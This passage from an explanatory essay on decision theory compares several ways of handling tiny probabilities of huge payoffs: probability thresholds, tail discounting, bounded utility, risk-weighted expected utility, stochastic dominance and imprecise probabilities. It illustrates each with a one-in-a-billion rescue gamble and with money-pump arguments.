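With Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, the gamble is worth nothing and the rescuer saves the one life. With Monton's, a one-in-a-billion chance is about two million times the threshold, so the rescuer gambles. Monton thinks people may set their own thresholds, within reason. Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, thinks discounting is permissible but not required. He lets the threshold vary with the situation, and thinks it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, such as this one.

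Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging would very probably leave an expected-utility maximiser poor and close to death for no good reason. A threshold below which risks can be ignored can also help people who believe in absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* considers people who think killing an innocent person is always wrong. Such a threshold would let them perform acts that carry a minuscule risk of killing someone, such as driving to work.

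Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues instead that evidence rarely settles what a very small probability is, so people sometimes have good reason to treat it as zero. This argument fits the mugger better than it fits a lottery with known odds. But evidence too weak to distinguish 10⁻⁹ from zero probably can't distinguish it from 10⁻⁷ either, so the weakness of the evidence doesn't show that people should round down.

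Any threshold also allows some gambles that seem as bad as the ones it excludes. If utility is unbounded and the threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure good. Someone who finds this absurd at 1 in 3 quadrillion is unlikely to accept it at 1 in 2 quadrillion. Kosonen says a vague threshold might reduce this problem somewhat.

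### Outcomes that can be split

A discounter also has to decide what counts as one outcome. If each millisecond in which the certain rescue might happen is a separate outcome, the probability of each may fall below Buffon's threshold, and the rescue would then be worth nothing. An obvious solution is to treat outcomes as the same if the chooser doesn't care which of them happens.

That works for milliseconds, but suppose a plan is equally likely to save any number of people from 1 to 20,000. The rescuer cares about each additional life, and each total has a probability of 1 in 20,000. Buffon would have to ignore every total, although the plan saves about 10,000 people on average. He could lower his threshold to handle this case, but that wouldn't help with Kosonen's harder example, in which a dart is thrown at a board where every point brings a different utility. If each point has zero probability,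 any threshold above zero would still exclude them all.

Dropping unlikely outcomes can also make an improvement look like a mistake. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of saving ten people and otherwise saves nobody, so it's worth five lives. The plan is then improved so that one success in a million saves eleven people instead of ten. The chance of saving eleven is 1 in 2 million, so a discounter using Buffon's threshold drops that outcome. This leaves slightly less than a 50% chance of saving ten, so the improved plan is worth only 4.9999975 lives. Using the ignored outcomes only to break ties doesn't help, because the two plans aren't tied.

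Kosonen finds that a version called tail discounting avoids these problems. The chooser ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends. In the plan that saves between 1 and 20,000 people, a chooser using Buffon's threshold would drop the two lowest totals and the two highest, and the average would stay the same. Alexander Pruss (2022) prefers to keep the extreme outcomes but limit their utilities, lowering any above an upper limit to that limit and raising any below a lower limit to that one. In the shared gamble, the trillion lives lie in the top tail, so with Buffon's threshold the rescuer still chooses the certain life under either version.

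### Small risks that add up

Lundgren and Stefánsson object in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as a person's certain death, or is impossible for ordinary people to use. ("De minimis" is the legal term for something too trivial to matter.) Suppose a company skips 100,000 independent safety checks, and each omission has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a worker. Managers who apply Buffon's threshold to each omission will ignore them all, although the chance of at least one death is over 99%. They could apply it to the total risk instead, but then they would have to add up every risk before ignoring any, which would take information that nobody has.

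*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. That is a weaker claim than saying the principle is the right standard of choice, since a rule of thumb can be useful just because it saves time.

The same thing happens when a risk is spread over many people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires into the air during a celebration and the crowd enjoys a few seconds of excitement. If the bullet has a 90% chance of hitting one of 50,000 people, each person's risk is about 1 in 56,000. Buffon would let each of them ignore that risk, so firing seems better for everyone, even though it will probably injure someone.

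The error can also stop people from helping. Suppose 50,000 teams can each try to deflect an asteroid, and each attempt has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding. If they all try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. If each team ignores its own chance of success and doesn't try because trying requires a small sacrifice, the asteroid hits.

Discounters can ask whether all the teams together, rather than each team alone, have a worthwhile chance. This deals with the asteroid, but what one team should do then depends on how many other teams exist, even if they are far away and can't affect each other. It also changes how discounters assess the shared gamble. If ten billion rescuers on different planets each face an independent copy of it, the chance that at least one gamble succeeds is 99.995%. A single success saves a trillion people, 100 times as many as all the certain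 rescues combined.

Kosonen argues partly on these grounds that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism. But the choice of threshold still matters, because Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of AI safety work prevents a catastrophe is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith tries to avoid the problem with a measure of risk that doesn't depend on probability. On his view, people may ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal enough. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is improbable, but it needs no more explanation than any other ticket winning. If that makes it normal, his rule would not let the rescuer ignore a one-in-a-billion lottery, though they could probably ignore a stranger's magic powers. Degrees of abnormality don't add up as probabilities do, so many negligible risks needn't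 combine into a serious one. Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three objections to this theory as well. Smith replies to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines possible changes.

### How a discounter can pay for nothing

Kosonen's most serious objection is that people who ignore probabilities below some threshold can be led into a sure loss. They violate the independence axiom, because mixing one gamble with another can push its probabilities below the threshold.

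Suppose a rescuer ignores any chance below 1 in 10 million, and the shared gamble has two draws. The first succeeds 1 time in 1,000 and the second 1 time in a million. The rescuer has a ticket that saves one life if the first draw succeeds. If it does, somebody will offer the rescuer the second draw, which could save a trillion lives, in place of that one life.

Before the first draw, a plan to swap has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, which the rescuer ignores, so they want to keep their ticket. But if the first draw succeeds, the remaining chance is one in a million, which they can no longer ignore and which is worth a million lives in expectation. They know they would then swap, so they pay a penny now to prevent the offer. They could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the swap.

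Yoaav Isaacs had already argued that discounters get into trouble over a series of choices. Monton and Nicholas Smith answered that people should judge similar choices together. Kosonen says this reply can't be used here. The rescuer could instead plan to refuse the swap and stick to that plan. But when the time came, they would have to turn down what they then considered a million lives for the sake of one.

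Some philosophers would ignore only outcomes the chooser knows won't happen, which avoids setting a numerical threshold directly. Kosonen shows that this leads to the same trap. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket that wins a modest prize for five correct numbers, and if it wins, you can exchange it for one that needs all seven. You may know today that you won't get all seven. Once five have come up, you no longer know that, so you would accept the exchange. Today you would therefore pay to prevent it.

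Fanatics aren't safe from sure losses either. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen describes a fanatic with a ticket for a St Petersburg game whose prizes are all slightly larger than usual. Whatever prize they win, they will pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game. Knowing this, they pay $50 beforehand to avoid being offered the exchange.

### Bounded utility

People with bounded utility avoid these traps, because they can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Kosonen points out that standard versions of expected utility theory require a bound. Without one, a St Petersburg ticket could have infinite expected utility, and any chance of getting it, however small, would be better than a finite good, which would violate the continuity axiom.

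The verdict again depends on how quickly utility approaches its limit. Take u(n) = n/(n + K), where K is the number of lives at which utility reaches half its maximum:

| K | Utility of one life for certain | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0196 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first rescuer refuses the gamble, the second is almost indifferent, and the third accepts it. A bounded rescuer in effect has a probability threshold that depends on what they would give up. With K = 50, a rescuer who can save one person for certain won't gamble on less than about a 2% chance of success, however many people the gamble could save. If they can save 1,000 people for certain, they won't accept less than a 95% chance, even of saving everyone who will ever live.

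This assumes that the rescuer counts only the people they save. If n counts everyone with a happy life, and eight billion of them already exist, the rescuer with K = 50 changes their mind, as they did about the 1% gamble. One more life adds about 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ to utility, while the gamble adds about 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ in expectation, about eight times as much.

They could apply the bound only to the difference they make themselves. But then, by their own measures, a million rescuers who each save a million people together achieve nearly a million times as much as one rescuer who saves the same trillion alone. It would be odd if the value of saving people depended so heavily on how many rescuers shared the work.

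A bound also distorts choices between small and large harms. Kosonen takes an example from Beckstead and Thomas in which a coin decides between creating happy lives and causing headaches:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | Many happy lives | One headache |
| Second option | Far more happy lives | Two headaches |

If "many" already brings utility close to its upper limit, the extra lives add almost nothing, and the first option can be better because it risks one fewer headache. Similarly, if utility has a lower limit, the chance of giving one more person a lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of creating a vast number of extra miserable lives.

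Kosonen shows that combining a bound with the view that total wellbeing is what matters sometimes leads to choices that are better for nobody in a group and worse for some. This is awkward for defenders who say that a bound only makes people cautious and leaves every life worth the same. For example, suppose 1,000 people can each have ten more happy years for certain, or let one coin flip decide whether they all get 21 years or none. If each person values every year equally, they all prefer the flip, which gives them 10.5 years on average. But with years in place of lives and K = 50, the certain option has a utility of 0.995 and the flip has 0.499, so the bounded planner chooses the certain option against everyone's preference.

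Some theorists accepted bounded utility because they thought infinite expected utilities could not be compared. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) weakens that reason by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, to give the St Petersburg game a precise infinite value. This requires either dropping the continuity axiom or allowing infinitely small probabilities in it. But the shared gamble has only two outcomes and its expected value was always finite, so someone who uses this method still takes it.

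### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

In expected utility theory, people can be cautious only if they value extra lives or dollars less and less. The philosopher Lara Buchak lets them be cautious about risk itself. In her risk-weighted expected utility, the chooser lists the outcomes from worst to best. They start with the utility of the worst outcome, which they are sure to get at least, and then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability:

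REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the chance of getting the second-worst outcome or better, p₃ the chance of getting the third-worst or better, and so on. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes a 50% chance of an improvement count as 25%.

If each life has a utility of 1, this cautious rescuer values the shared gamble at

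0 + (10⁻⁹)² × 10¹² = 10⁻⁶ lives

so they save the one person. Somebody less cautious, with r(p) = p^1.2, would value it at about 16 lives and accept.

Squaring makes small chances of disaster more important. Suppose an act has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a trillion people and otherwise does nothing. The worst outcome is now −10¹², and avoiding it is the improvement:

−10¹² + (1 − 10⁻⁹)² × 10¹² ≈ −2,000 lives

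That is twice the expected loss of 1,000. The same person divides the value of a one-in-a-billion chance of something good by a billion and doubles the importance of a one-in-a-billion danger. They would count the exploding-stars bound for RHIC as 240 deaths instead of 120.

Many people would welcome that result, but risk aversion can also count against human survival. According to Mogensen (2024), Buchak thinks people choosing for others should be strongly risk-averse by default, especially when their decisions mainly affect future people. Richard Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse theory can then favour hastening human extinction, because most ways of making a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one slightly more likely.

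Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of survival is 20, but its risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² is −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, which is lower than the value of extinction. Pettigrew thinks morality requires risk aversion, but he presents this conclusion as a challenge to longtermism, not as a reason to hasten extinction.

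Buchak's theory also violates independence. Compare these plans, again with r(p) = p²:

| Plan | Chances | Risk-weighted lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 lives for certain | 100 |
| B | 10% chance of 200, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of none | 99.01 |
| C | 11% chance of 100, otherwise none | 1.21 |
| D | 10% chance of 200, otherwise none | 2 |

The cautious person prefers A to B, but D to C. C and D are A and B with an 89% chance of saving 100 people removed from each. Independence requires that removing the same chance from both options not reverse the preference.

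This violation can also cost the rescuer money. Suppose there is an 89% chance that 100 people survive whatever the rescuer does. In the other 11% of cases, the rescuer has to choose between saving 100 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of saving 200. Beforehand, they prefer the certain option, which amounts to plan A. But once they know they face the choice, they value the gamble at (10/11)² × 200, or about 165 lives, so they will take it. They would therefore pay in advance to remove the gamble.

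*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* explains that, on Buchak's view, a person's attitude to risk reflects their own judgement about how to pursue their goals. Someone who prefers A may then reasonably care that it is the only plan that can't fail. That makes the pattern understandable, but the rescuer who pays to remove an option they could refuse still loses money.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

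Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that asks much less of people. They have to respect stochastic dominance, which Wilkinson also assumed, but may otherwise choose any option. In symbols, A dominates B if

P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every level of value x

and A's chance is strictly greater for at least one level.

In the shared gamble, neither option dominates, because the certain rescue gives a better chance of saving at least one person and the gamble gives a better chance of saving at least two. The rule therefore allows the rescuer to choose either. By itself, though, the rule is far too lenient, because it would also allow the rescuer to save one person for certain instead of taking a 99.9999% chance of saving a trillion.

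Tarsney's answer is that people never choose against an empty background. They are uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains, and they should look at the total. As the example about the Indus Valley showed, a gamble can then come to dominate a sure good. At any level x, saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the universe falls short of x by no more than one life. The trillion lives make the difference if it falls short by no more than a trillion, but the rescuer saves them only one time in a billion. The gamble therefore dominates if, for every x,

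P(short by up to 1) ≤ 10⁻⁹ × P(short by up to 10¹²)

and the inequality is strict for some x. Whether this is true depends on how wide the uncertainty is and on the shape of its tails. Suppose that errors in either direction become rarer at a steady exponential rate, so that being another thousand lives out always divides the probability density by the same factor. The inequality is then true when the rescuer's best guess about the rest of the universe is typically wrong by more than about a billion lives. Most people know much less than that about the universe. If so, the rescuer has to gamble, just as an expected-value maximiser does.

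The uncertainty has to be about one divided by the chance of success, in units of the sure good:

| Chance of success | Typical error needed before the gamble can dominate one sure life |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 lives |
| One in a billion | about a billion lives |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 10²⁰ lives |

This explains why Tarsney can agree with expected value about most ordinary risks without giving in to every mugger. With these tails, a rescuer whose estimate is typically wrong by a trillion lives may refuse a 10⁻²⁰ chance of any prize, because a larger prize doesn't reduce the uncertainty needed to make accepting obligatory. The shared gamble is close to the limit of what Tarsney thinks uncertainty about inhabited planets could cover.

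*Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* applies the argument to people who avoid speculative research because they prefer a guaranteed small payoff. With enough uncertainty about the universe, the speculative option can offer at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Tarsney's rule may therefore forbid refusing long shots, even for someone who uses it to justify refusing them.

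The rule's weakness is that a choice can depend on facts that seem irrelevant to it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the gamble never dominates, however wide the curve is, because the probability falls too steeply in the far lower tail, whose shape nobody can observe. In the Indus Valley example, learning exactly how much value there is elsewhere would free the rescuer to refuse, though Tarsney's defenders can reply that nobody will ever learn this. Kosonen also objects that the rule can still sometimes require a fanatical choice.

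### Probabilities without an exact value

The rescuer in the shared gamble knows that the chance is one in a billion, but a person facing Pascal's mugger has little idea what the chance is. Some philosophers think such a person shouldn't pretend to have an exact number. They represent the person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, which often gives an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

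Suppose the evidence allows any chance of success from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The gamble is then worth between 0.001 and a million lives in expectation. It breaks even with the certain rescue at 10⁻¹², which lies inside the range. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable if at least one probability in the range makes it best, so the rescuer may choose either. The rule permits both options whenever the range includes the break-even point, and people's ranges for tiny probabilities may easily cover many powers of ten.

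A person who wants a definite answer can compare the lowest expected values. The gamble's is 0.001 and the certain rescue's is 1, so they save the one life. This rule leads to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones. The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that the probability of black is below a third, and the second that it is above a third.

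Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that such agents will, under general conditions, give up for no gain something they could have kept for free. Earlier arguments of this kind usually assumed that rational people expect to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson don't need that assumption, so an ambiguity-averse person can't avoid their conclusion by rejecting it.

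Someone who uses the permissive rule doesn't have to prefer known chances, but they can still miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose their probability that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 20% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't, and another pays $15 if it doesn't rain and costs $10 if it does. The expected value of each bet ranges from −$5 to $10, so they may refuse both in turn, although taking both would earn them $5 whether or not it rains.

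Elga concludes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a perfectly rational person would have exact probabilities, though two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones. His opponents reply that vague evidence can make an exact belief unreasonable, even for someone with unlimited time to think. They could also advise people to consider the two bets together. In the mugger's case, Elga's view awkwardly requires the person to act on an exact number that they can't justify over one a thousand times smaller.

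### What happens when the prize grows

A mugger can always name a larger number. If the prize rises from a trillion lives to 10³⁰ and the probability stays the same, some of the rescuers who refused will change their minds:

| Rule | Prize of 10¹² lives | Prize of 10³⁰ lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | Gamble | Gamble |
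| Bounded utility, K = 50, counting only lives saved | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bounded utility, K = 8 billion, counting only lives saved | Gamble | Gamble |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Refuse | Gamble |
| Stochastic dominance, ignoring the rest of the universe | Either | Either |
| Stochastic dominance, wide exponential uncertainty | Gamble | Gamble |
| Chance between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, permissive rule | Either | Gamble |

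Buchak's cautious rescuer takes the gamble once the prize passes 10¹⁸ lives. The rescuer with a range of probabilities has to take it once the prize passes 10¹⁵ lives, because even the lowest probability then favours gambling. If the range went down to zero, this rescuer could refuse however large the prize was, but could also ignore any danger whose probability they couldn't show to be above zero.
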